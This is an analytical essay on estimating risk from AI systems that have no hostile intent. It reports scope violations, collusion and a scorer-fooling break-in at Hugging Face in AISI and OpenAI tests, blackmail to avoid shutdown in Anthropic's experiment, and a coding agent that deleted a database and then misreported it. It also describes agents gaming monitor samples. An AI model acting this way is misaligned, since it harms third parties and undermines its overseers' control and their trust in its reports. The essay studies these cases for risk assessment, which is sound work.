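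In September, AISI reported a larger difference between OpenAI's models in simulated security tests where some software was out of bounds. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

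The 21 per cent and 29.2 per cent figures do not measure how often these models misbehave for customers. In both tests, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It also chose hacking tasks, whereas most customers want help with something else. In the earlier test, it allowed internet access without telling the agents to stay away from real people, and faulty instructions in some runs implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

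The simulation itself may also affect how a model behaves. A model that detects signs of a simulation might behave better because somebody may be watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results for Astra.

To estimate a deployment rate from a test rate, an analyst would need to know how often real use resembles the test. Suppose Astra attacks out-of-bounds software in 29.2 per cent of runs that resemble the test and never in other runs. If one run in 100 resembles the test, the overall rate is about 29 in 10,000. If only one in 100,000 does, the rate is about 3 in a million, a thousand times lower, although the measured propensity is the same. The classifiers would lower both rates by blocking attacks.

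OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. It found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, partly on the basis of a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. That is about 6 and 13 in every 10,000 tasks. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but both findings can be true. Astra may behave better than Sol on everyday programming and worse on a hacking task with tempting targets nearby. A description of a model's propensity is therefore incomplete unless it names the conditions in which the model was tested.

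### Small rates and many runs

Even a very low propensity can matter if people run the system often enough. Take an invented rate of 1 harmful event in 10,000 runs. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.9999. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of *n* runs go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one event is:

1 − 0.9999^*n*

For 30,000 runs this gives 1 − 0.05, or about 95 per cent.

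| Independent runs | Chance of at least one event | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

An analyst would give little attention to a person who had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm on any given day. But a popular AI system could complete 30,000 runs in a morning, and if each run carried the same chance of harm, about three would be expected to cause it. The estimate should therefore include the system's exposure, meaning the number of runs and what they can reach, as well as its propensity.

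By the same arithmetic, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent runs without an event to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If all 122 of AISI's runs had been independent and without an event, they would have ruled out only rates above about 2.4 per cent. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI makes the related point that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

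Copies of a model, however, share the same trained weights and therefore the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new model has a hidden flaw that causes harm in 1 of every 100 runs, and that otherwise it never causes harm. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of events in 30,000 runs is still 3. But the chance of any event is now only about 1 per cent, and if the flaw is there, about 300 events will follow. That many at once might overwhelm an organisation that could cope with three separate incidents.

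Copies of a model can also prompt one another to act. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined, although at least one declined after judging the activity malicious. It would make no sense to count this as 700 independent decisions to attack, because most of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages.

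Shared flaws also make successful tests less reassuring. If a flaw appears only when the task is impossible, 30,000 successful runs on solvable tasks give almost no evidence of whether the system has it. Evaluators would learn more from fewer runs on a wider variety of tasks.

### The aim can come from the capability

Analysts can use a number for propensity in place of intent, but this doesn't restore the old formula. The spies in GTG-1002 wanted other people's secrets before they used Claude, but no agent had any aim involving Hugging Face when OpenAI started its test. The aim developed during the run, and capability, task and setting each helped produce it.

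The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. The shared internal system let them organise, and the test's published description gave them a mistaken idea of the scorer. Capability contributed too, because less able agents would not have worked out the flags and then worried about how to make them look legitimate. They would probably have failed the task and stopped.

Capability also affects the measurement. AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent counts only completed attacks, so a model that lacks the skill to complete one will score zero however often it tries. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra could reflect a greater tendency to attack, greater skill at finishing, or both. A rate of attempts, like AISI's figures for cheating, is easier to interpret, though even attempting to cheat requires some capability.

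Balesni and colleagues split the risk from a scheming AI into terms that allow for this dependence:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the terms is valid even though they are related, because each is conditional on the one before. Because of this conditioning, nobody can estimate the middle term from a model that is unable to scheme. A spotless record from last year's weaker model is weak evidence of what this year's model will do once it can scheme. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind this term was too immature to be the main support for a safety argument, and they expected any numbers to be badly calibrated.

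An invented example shows how large the error can be. A model has a 0.05 chance of attempting a break-in and a 0.2 chance of succeeding if it tries, so the chance of a successful break-in is 0.01. Its successor has a 0.6 chance of succeeding if it tries. An analyst who assumes the chance of an attempt is still 0.05 will expect the overall chance to triple to 0.03. But if the successor's greater ability makes break-ins a more attractive way to finish tasks, and the chance of an attempt rises to 0.3, the overall chance is 0.18, six times the analyst's estimate.

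Greater capability could also make a model less likely to cheat, because it may be able to solve its task honestly where a weaker model would not. Nobody yet knows whether this effect is stronger in general than the opposite one.

Unlike an agency that watches terrorists, developers can change the conditions that produce a system's aim. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or told the agents how it would score them, most would probably have had no reason to access Hugging Face. Such changes would not always be enough. In some of AISI's runs, the agent targeted real people even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

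## Existing categories for harm without an enemy

Governments and companies assess many dangers that nobody intends, such as floods, disk failures and pandemics. If harm from an AI system belongs with these, analysts can leave out intent and estimate likelihood in some other way. They already have several categories for such harm, although people created them mostly for dangers other than AI.

### Errors and failures in NIST's guide

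NIST's guide for people who protect computer systems has scales for capability, intent and targeting, but assessors use them for only one of its four types of "threat source". The term also covers sources with no hostile purpose. The examples in the table come from The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a summary for companies that follow the guide.

| Type | Examples | What assessors grade |
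|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations, states | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes by ordinary or privileged users | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, cooling or software | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters, power cuts | Range of effects |

Range of effects means how much of an organisation's computing an event affects, from few if any systems, none of them critical, to almost all of them. Assessors can rate likelihood by frequency. A non-adversarial event gets the top grade if it happens more than 100 times a year, the middle grade if between one and ten times a year, and the bottom grade if less than once a decade.

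These scales suit an AI system fairly well. Suppose a system causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 runs. At 30,000 runs a day, it would cause about 1,100 harmful events a year, which is well into the top grade. At 30 runs a day, it would cause about one a year, which is in the middle grade. The range of effects would depend mostly on what the system has permission to change.

It is harder to say which type an AI system belongs to. An outline of the method, ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, describes accidental sources as "erroneous actions taken by individuals" in their everyday work. Structural sources are things that fail because of age, lack of resources or conditions beyond their normal limits. The Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system was not an individual, and it had not worn out. Assessors could stretch either type to cover it, and the grade would be the same.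 A bigger difficulty is that past frequency is a good guide only while the source stays the same. Last year's disk failures help predict this year's, but developers replace AI models every few months.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) compares malicious and non-malicious risks on a single chart. Officials described a reasonable worst case for each of 89 risks, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, and estimated the chance that it would happen at least once. For floods and accidents, they used data, modelling and expert analysis. For terrorism and cyber attacks, they weighed the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turned the result into a percentage.

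Officials look five years ahead for non-malicious risks but only two years ahead for malicious ones. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that malicious threats "can change much more quickly". This is reasonable, but the label then affects the score. An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 4 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years, which scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood, and about a 10 per cent chance in five years, which scores 4. If officials ever put a loss-of-control scenario on the chart, they would have to label it malicious or non-malicious before they could score it.

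Officials have so far avoided the choice. According to Tech Monitor (2023), AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Officials listed it among the "chronic" risks, long-term challenges that gradually weaken the economy or national security, and did not plot it on the chart. They said, for example, that AI might increase misinformation and, if the country handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI.

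In July 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials considered the usual probabilistic methods less effective for such risks and held workshops on possible futures instead. The AI entry covers bias, lost jobs, fraud, cyber attacks and bioweapons. In all the hostile acts it describes, people use AI to carry them out, and it contains no loss-of-control scenario.

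A member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include one. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The *National Risk Register 2026* came out on 14 July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face. Its seven new risks include interference in British democracy (Defence Online, 2026). It still lists AI as a chronic risk, but the officials responsible for each acute risk must now show how AI could make that risk worse.

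The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response. An AI system that disabled hospital networks would surely qualify. Officials could plan for it under cyber attack, which they assess partly through intent, or under "digital resilience failure", a risk they added in 2026 after the global IT outage of July 2024. A faulty software update caused that outage, and nobody intended harm. Hospitals would need much the same emergency plans in either case, which may be why the gap has not troubled officials more. But a team working on prevention would need to know whether to look for an attacker or a fault.

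### Threats without enemies

Scholars began arguing about whether such dangers belonged in security assessments before the Cold War ended. In "Redefining Security" (1983), the political scientist Richard Ullman objected that American governments defined security in almost entirely military terms. He defined a threat by its effects, as a sequence of events that could drastically and quickly degrade life for a state's inhabitants or seriously narrow its government's choices. An earthquake or an epidemic could meet this definition as easily as an invasion. The idea's best-known name comes from *Threats Without Enemies*, a 1993 book on environmental insecurity edited by Gwyn Prins.

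American intelligence agencies applied the approach to disease in January 2000, when they published a national estimate of the danger from infections such as HIV and tuberculosis. They had no adversary to study, so they worked from infection and death rates, drug resistance and the state of health care, and wrote three scenarios for the next 20 years. The 2026 British register also rates a pandemic without considering intent, giving it a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years and the highest impact score.

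Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, thought it was a mistake to extend national security to environmental damage. He argued in a 1990 article that violence is highly intentional, while environmental damage is mostly a side effect of other activities. He also worried that institutions built for war would bring habits such as secrecy and dividing the world into us and them. Some of this applies to AI, since an agency that treats a faulty model as an enemy may classify details that other developers need to avoid repeating an incident. But no single party causes climate change, whereas an AI model has a developer who can retrain it or switch it off.

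### Normal accidents and high reliability

Technology that people build and run is closer to AI than the weather is, and engineers and sociologists have studied its failures for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the pumps' valves closed. A relief valve then opened, as it should, but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, and operators thought it meant the valve had shut. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much.

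No single fault would have done much damage. Perrow blamed two features of the plant as a whole. It was interactively complex: its parts could affect one another in ways nobody had planned or could easily see. It was also tightly coupled, so one failure led to the next before anyone could step in. He argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design, not because they are common. Extra safety devices may not help much, because each one adds parts that can interact.

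The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first half of this theory well. The impossible tasks, the shared internal system and the published description of the test were each fairly harmless, but their combination surprised everyone. The break-in fits the second half less well, because the agents spent days on their message board before they attacked, and anyone reading it could have stopped them.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. They found that on American aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and earned praise for reporting their own mistakes. The researchers concluded that an organisation can manage complexity well enough to avoid most accidents.

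In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the base's fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

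AI developers could adopt many practices from aircraft carriers, including the rule that anyone may stop the operation. But carrier crews learn by repeating the same tasks with equipment they understand, while staff at an AI company work with a system that changes several times a year and that nobody fully understands. Perrow's theory is also limited because he gave no exact way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it hard to predict which AI systems are likely to have accidents.

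### Hazard analysis for an intelligence agency's AI

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a more practical method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). She treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI and points out that older methods work best on systems that do not learn or adapt and whose failures engineers can trace to a broken part.

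Their example is a hypothetical national intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat conversations and flags possible bomb threats. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and injuries, and the states that could lead to them, such as a threat that nobody flags. They then draw the control structure, in which staff tell the agent what to flag and receive samples of its decisions with the reasons for them. Next, they look for instructions that are unsafe because they are missing, harmful, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each part of the structure could produce such a failure, as in the table.

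| Part of the system | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Staff who supervise the agent | They come to depend on it and stop correcting its mistakes |
| Route by which instructions reach it | Approval and testing delay an update while plotters change how they talk |
| The agent | It learned in training to value privacy, so it does not flag chats that would identify people |
| Samples that staff review | The agent predicts which decisions they will check, and follows instructions only in those |

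In another scenario, staff order the agent to flag every use of a certain word, and it rightly refuses because the false alarms would overwhelm them. When they force it to comply, they miss a real threat. An assessor who asked only whether the agent obeyed would count this as a success.

The method partly avoids the question of intent, which is useful. Staff need to prevent the agent from gaming their samples whether the cause is scheming or an accident of training, and an obvious remedy, random sampling, is the same in both cases. But the method produces a list of scenarios without likelihoods, so the agency would still need another way to decide which to deal with first. Some scenarios are also rather speculative, and nobody has tried the framework on a working system of this kind. Barrett and colleagues considered only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that includes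 AI. They left out groups of interacting agents, which were the problem at Hugging Face, and they leave open whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than today's.

### Barriers against something that searches

The main objection to treating AI as a hazard like a flood is that an AI might look for a way around a safeguard, while a flood does not. Engineers rely on floods not doing this when they put one barrier behind another. If each barrier fails in one of every 100 floods, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one of every 10,000.

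Suppose an AI agent faces two barriers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of giving way at each attempt. The agent can try 100 times at the first and, if it gets through, 100 times at the second. Its chance of passing each one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and its chance of passing both is about 40 per cent. An accident model that used the flood figure of 1 in 10,000 would understate the risk by a factor of about 4,000. These calculations assume that the agent learns nothing from failing. A system that learns, or that has a thousand copies sharing what they find, would do better.

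Analysts who switch to an enemy model to account for this describe the searching correctly, but they also assume malice. They may look for a grudge or an ally behind the system, and may expect it to keep attacking after it has what it needs. The guard in Duluth similarly thought he saw a saboteur because he had been trained to expect them.

The closest match to AI in the 2023 register is probably antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. The microbes find ways around these drugs without any malice. Officials estimated that resistance causes almost 1.3 million deaths a year worldwide and 7,600 in the UK. Health services respond by monitoring which drugs still work and holding some in reserve, and neither measure depends on judging intent.

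The comparison with antibiotic resistance is still not very close. Bacteria adapt through random mutation, over many generations, to drugs they have already been exposed to. An AI agent can read about a safeguard before encountering it and plan a way around it in minutes, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with a scorer that didn't exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes a related problem with the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but if the system then escapes control, that vulnerability has produced a new threat, and the two terms are no longer separate.

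### Trusted access and the insider

Security officials also use the category of insider threat, which covers both malice and carelessness. An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's buildings, systems or secrets. Since 2012, American government policy has defined the insider threat as the danger that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This includes both an employee who sells documents and one who leaves them on a train by mistake.

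Other schemes split insiders into separate categories. NIST puts trusted and privileged insiders under adversarial sources, and users who make mistakes under accidental ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (2010) separates deliberate acts from inadvertent ones, and has a third class for people who fail to act. An investigator has to know what kind of act occurred before using either scheme, but the insider category can be used earlier, when an organisation knows only that somebody inside could do damage.

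The insider category suits AI agents for the same reason. Companies give agents passwords, email accounts and permission to change live systems, so a firewall against outsiders doesn't stop them. The usual precautions against insiders also work without establishing motive. An organisation can limit each person's access to what the job requires, keep records of what they do, and require a second person to approve dangerous steps. These precautions carry over to an AI agent with little change, provided that the approver isn't a copy of the agent.

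### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic made the comparison explicit in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), whose subtitle calls language models potential insider threats. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the main scenario, a model managed a company's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that the company was changing its goals, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

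Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could be enough to prompt harmful behaviour, and models that faced neither almost never did harm. Models told not to endanger people or use personal information in this way blackmailed less often but did not stop. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential designs to a rival company whose aims matched their own instructions.

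The scenario was easy to criticise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had closed off the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together might have led the model to connect them, as a reader would in a short story. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said the team tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone. Claude's 96 per cent blackmail rate is therefore a poor estimate of its behaviour outside the experiment. But the prompt then worked, he said, on other companies' models without being tuned for them, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

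The models may also have detected that they were in a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was probably in an evaluation. This is evidence against the idea that models used blackmail only because the scenario was obviously fictional, though what a model writes may not reflect what causes its behaviour. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

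Later results on this test have been more encouraging. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez gave models a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, as well-run companies do for worried employees. Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the rate of blackmail fell from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic said its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because newer models are better at recognising tests and this one has been public since June 2025.

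A case outside the laboratory occurred in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. An anonymous person who claimed to run the agent later said they had not told it to do this, but outsiders could not confirm the claim. As in the experiment, an agent tried to put personal pressure on someone who stood in its way.

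The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved more like contractors cutting corners to pass an inspection than like employees with a grievance. Nobody had threatened to replace them, and they were after information about a test. An organisation that watched only for signs of self-preservation would have missed them.

### What a human insider has that an AI agent lacks

Much of what investigators know about insiders concerns their lives outside work. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of Soviet sources to Moscow in 1985, when he was in debt. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work on a salary of less than $70,000, but his colleagues were slow to act on these signs. An AI agent has no divorce, drinking problem or foreign relatives to investigate, and no bank account unless somebody gives it one. Vetting has no close equivalent either, because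 a new model has no former employers to interview and the previous version's record may not apply to it.

Deterrence is also much weaker for a model than for an employee. The prospect of losing their job or going to prison deters most employees, but nobody can imprison a model. Threatening to shut it down may even backfire, since the threat of shutdown was one of the things that led to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

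An employee is also a single person who remembers past work and stays recognisably the same from day to day. An AI agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, and thousands of copies may be working at once. If an agency finds that one copy of a model leaks documents, it has to suspect every other copy, whereas the colleagues of a disloyal officer are probably still loyal.

Investigators can rerun an AI incident with a detail changed, an advantage they don't have with people. They could not test whether Ames would still have gone to the Soviet embassy in 1985 if his debts had been paid off.

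## What analysts have proposed in place of intent

A threat assessor has to enter something for intent before an incident happens, so they cannot rely on rerunning it, as investigators can afterwards. One candidate is propensity, measured by repeated testing. Four groups of researchers suggested others between November 2025 and June 2026, and defence planners have a much older method that leaves intent out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after all four groups had published. The break-in is a fair test of their proposals because nobody could have written them to fit it.

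### The behaviour of the whole system

The Federation of American Scientists, an American think tank, stays closest to the old formula. It defines threat as intent times capability, which it calls a simple heuristic. It titles one section of its May 2026 report "Capability, Intent, and Control", but in that section it explains the danger from AI without mentioning intent. It describes emergent behaviour, meaning outcomes nobody programmed that arise when models, other software and people interact. It adds that even developers find advanced systems hard to interpret, and that systems which behave well separately may be unstable together. For example, automated trading programs can react to one another and cause rapid swings in market prices.

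None of this requires an aim. A market can crash while each trading program follows a sensible rule, and an analyst who looked for a program whose goal was to cause the crash would not find one.

The Federation returns to intent in its next chapter, which considers AI as a possible threat actor. The chapter relies on the idea of convergent instrumental goals, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Systems with very different final goals may adopt the same intermediate ones, because some things help with almost any goal. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. If the idea is right, an analyst can predict some of what a capable system will pursue without knowing its final goal.

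This prediction applies to every sufficiently capable system, so an analyst cannot use it to decide which of two models to worry about, or to estimate how strongly a model will pursue these intermediate goals when they conflict with its instructions. The Federation reports critics' objection that a model which resists shutdown in an artificial test may not do so spontaneously in real use, and acknowledges that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent. But its chapters on risk and threat never explain how an analyst would assess whether a particular system had such intent, or what evidence would count.

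The Federation wants assessors to study the setting instead: why an organisation is adopting AI, who oversees it, how staff work with it, and how a mistake could escalate. Assessors can do this with ordinary methods such as interviews and audits. A defence minister who wants to put AI into a command post would learn a good deal from the answers. But the answers are mostly about people, so two different models in the same command post would get nearly the same assessment.

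Like Perrow's theory of complex systems, the Federation's account fits much of what happened at Hugging Face, but "complex systems behave unexpectedly" would fit many other incidents just as well. OpenAI could not have used that idea in June to work out which of its tests to worry about.

### An entry for the agent's goal

Bollinger and colleagues, writing for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, do include an entry for intent. They use the Diamond Model, which cyber security analysts use to describe an intrusion in four parts: adversary, capability, infrastructure (the computers, accounts and services the adversary uses) and victim. They chose it partly because it starts from what analysts can observe and lets them leave a part blank. They also interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cyber security, open-source investigation and AI safety. They believe nobody had formally applied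 this kind of profiling to a non-human actor before.

They profile two hypothetical agents.

| Feature | Agent that escapes its developer | Agent that an institution deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Preserve its goal, and itself as a means to that goal | Do well on the measures it was given, such as cost or speed |
| Capability | Grows as the agent acquires computing power | Wide authority to make decisions, and skill at justifying them |
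| Infrastructure | Computing power and accounts outside the developer's control | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | Anyone whose resources it uses | The institution and those who depend on it |

Neither agent is malicious. In the example of the second type, a defence ministry gives an AI system control of its supply chain. The system tries to do what the ministry asked, but it pursues efficiency so aggressively that after six months some forward positions are short of supplies. The ministry finds out only when fighting starts.

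An escaped agent trying to preserve its goal will choose victims for their resources, so a company's politics or past quarrels are a poor guide to whether it is at risk. To assess a deployed agent, an analyst has to compare its decisions with what the institution wants. Bollinger and colleagues call this a judgement call, because all the agent's access is authorised and there may never be a single incident to investigate.

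The weakness is that the researchers assumed these intentions rather than inferring them from any agent's conduct. Garthoff criticised analysts of the Soviet Union for imputing intentions in much the same way. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's intent depends on its training and rewards, which outsiders may be unable to see, and say they use words such as "goals" for convenience, not as a claim about machine minds. But an analyst in a hurry may copy "preserve its goal" into an assessment as if it were a finding.

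The interviewees disagreed about how useful the comparison with human attackers is. One experienced investigator found it "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts studying a newly discovered hacking group with Russian backing can draw on decades of writing about Russia's aims, but nothing comparable exists for a rogue AI. The investigator likened dealing with a rogue AI to facing an alien invasion. Another interviewee would keep the comparison as long as analysts state which assumptions about people they are keeping and which they are dropping.

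Bollinger and colleagues reply that the alien comparison suits an escaped agent better than a deployed one. An agent in a ministry has instructions, permissions and a known place in the chain of command, all of which an analyst can study. This is a good reply, and it covers the incidents that have happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a written task and left thousands of messages explaining what they were doing.

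Attribution also changes, because investigators of suspicious activity by an AI system have to establish what kind of event it was before they can ask who was responsible, as they would after a human attack. The system may be misaligned, someone may have hijacked it, or it may be working normally in unusual conditions. One interviewee said that some accounts of AI "going rogue" may be publicity. The right response depends on the explanation, because a developer can retrain a misaligned model, but that will not stop a hijacker. Bollinger and colleagues find that intelligence analysts have no established way to tell these explanations apart. They recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, in which analysts list all the plausible explanations and look for evidence against each.

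Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident against which to check their profiles. The break-in a month later matched neither profile. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the score they had been given, as in the deployed-agent profile, but their victim was an outside company, as in the escaped-agent profile. The researchers had allowed for such mixtures, including an authorised system that starts to acquire outside resources. Even so, an analyst who had entered "preserve its goal" would have expected the agents to seek computing power or copy themselves elsewhere, whereas they were looking for information about a scorer.

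### A scale of warning signs

Intelligence agencies have long used a method called indications and warning, in which analysts watch for a list of signs that a harmful event is becoming more likely. During the Cold War, American analysts watched for missile launches and movements of troops and equipment. The US military defines an indicator as information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary" to take or reject a course of action.

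Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, keep the method but drop the adversary from the definition. For them, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it. They developed the framework at the Institute for Security and Technology, after four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers and two crisis exercises. They propose seven indicators:

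- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to be aligned;
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users;
- deception, or systematically creating false beliefs;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to restricted networks;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong objective because it happened to produce good results in training;
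- drift, or the gradual loss of alignment during use.

A chatbot trained on users' satisfaction ratings could show goal misgeneralisation. It might learn to agree with everyone because agreement earned high ratings in training, and then fail to correct a user's dangerous mistake.

The framework combines the indicators into a scale with six levels, numbered zero to five, although the researchers refer to five warning levels.

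| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled evaluations only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
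| 5 | Fundamental failure of control; corrections do not work; harm at scale |

An organisation could agree in advance what it would do at each level, so that technical staff and executives would not have to argue about it during a crisis. This is an advantage over the Diamond Model, which analysts can use to describe an actor but not to decide when to act.

Some of the proposed indicators still require a judgement about intent. An analyst can find unauthorised use of a network in a log, but cannot record "scheming" without judging what the system was trying to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make such a judgement about a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored. They conclude that the system expected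 people to intervene if they saw the error, and that it tried to prevent this. They may be right, but language models also invent data and give wrong answers when there is no error to conceal, so the assistant's actions alone do not show whether it was trying to hide what it had done.

The same case shows that the levels can be hard to apply. It was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2, but it also caused measurable harm and, on the researchers' reading, involved strategic concealment, both of which appear at Level 4. The summary wording does not make clear whether a case must meet all the conditions for a level or only one.

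The break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to place on the scale. It started in a controlled evaluation, which belongs at Level 1, but hundreds of agents attacked a real company and put some of their work into fooling a scorer. The scale depends on a boundary between testing and real use, and the agents crossed it. AISI's agents also crossed it when they targeted real people during a hacking exercise.

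Incident counts are also hard to convert into propensities. Bollinger and colleagues describe a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. The incidents amount to about 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, but the sample is skewed because people are more likely to share unusual conversations.

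The increase could mean that models were behaving worse, that more people were using them, or that more people were posting the results. The cause may not matter much to a government planning its emergency services, since more incidents mean more work. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know the rate of incidents relative to use, because growing use alone could raise the warning level even if no model has become worse.

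The levels do not give a probability either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. An agency that judged the world to be at Level 3 would not know whether the chance was above or below 5 per cent.

Finally, a warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as a military build-up does. But OpenAI's agents went from discovering a message board to attacking a company within days, so a committee that reviewed the warning level quarterly would have missed the whole episode.

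### How bad, how lasting and with what permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade possible loss-of-control events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has started). They set aside capability and propensity because they think researchers do not yet understand well enough how either contributes to loss of control.

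They wanted a graded scale because official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An AI system that cheats on a test could meet that definition today. The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude almost every incident so far. Two officials could therefore read the same incident report and disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

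Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then defined three degrees:

- a deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain;
- strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

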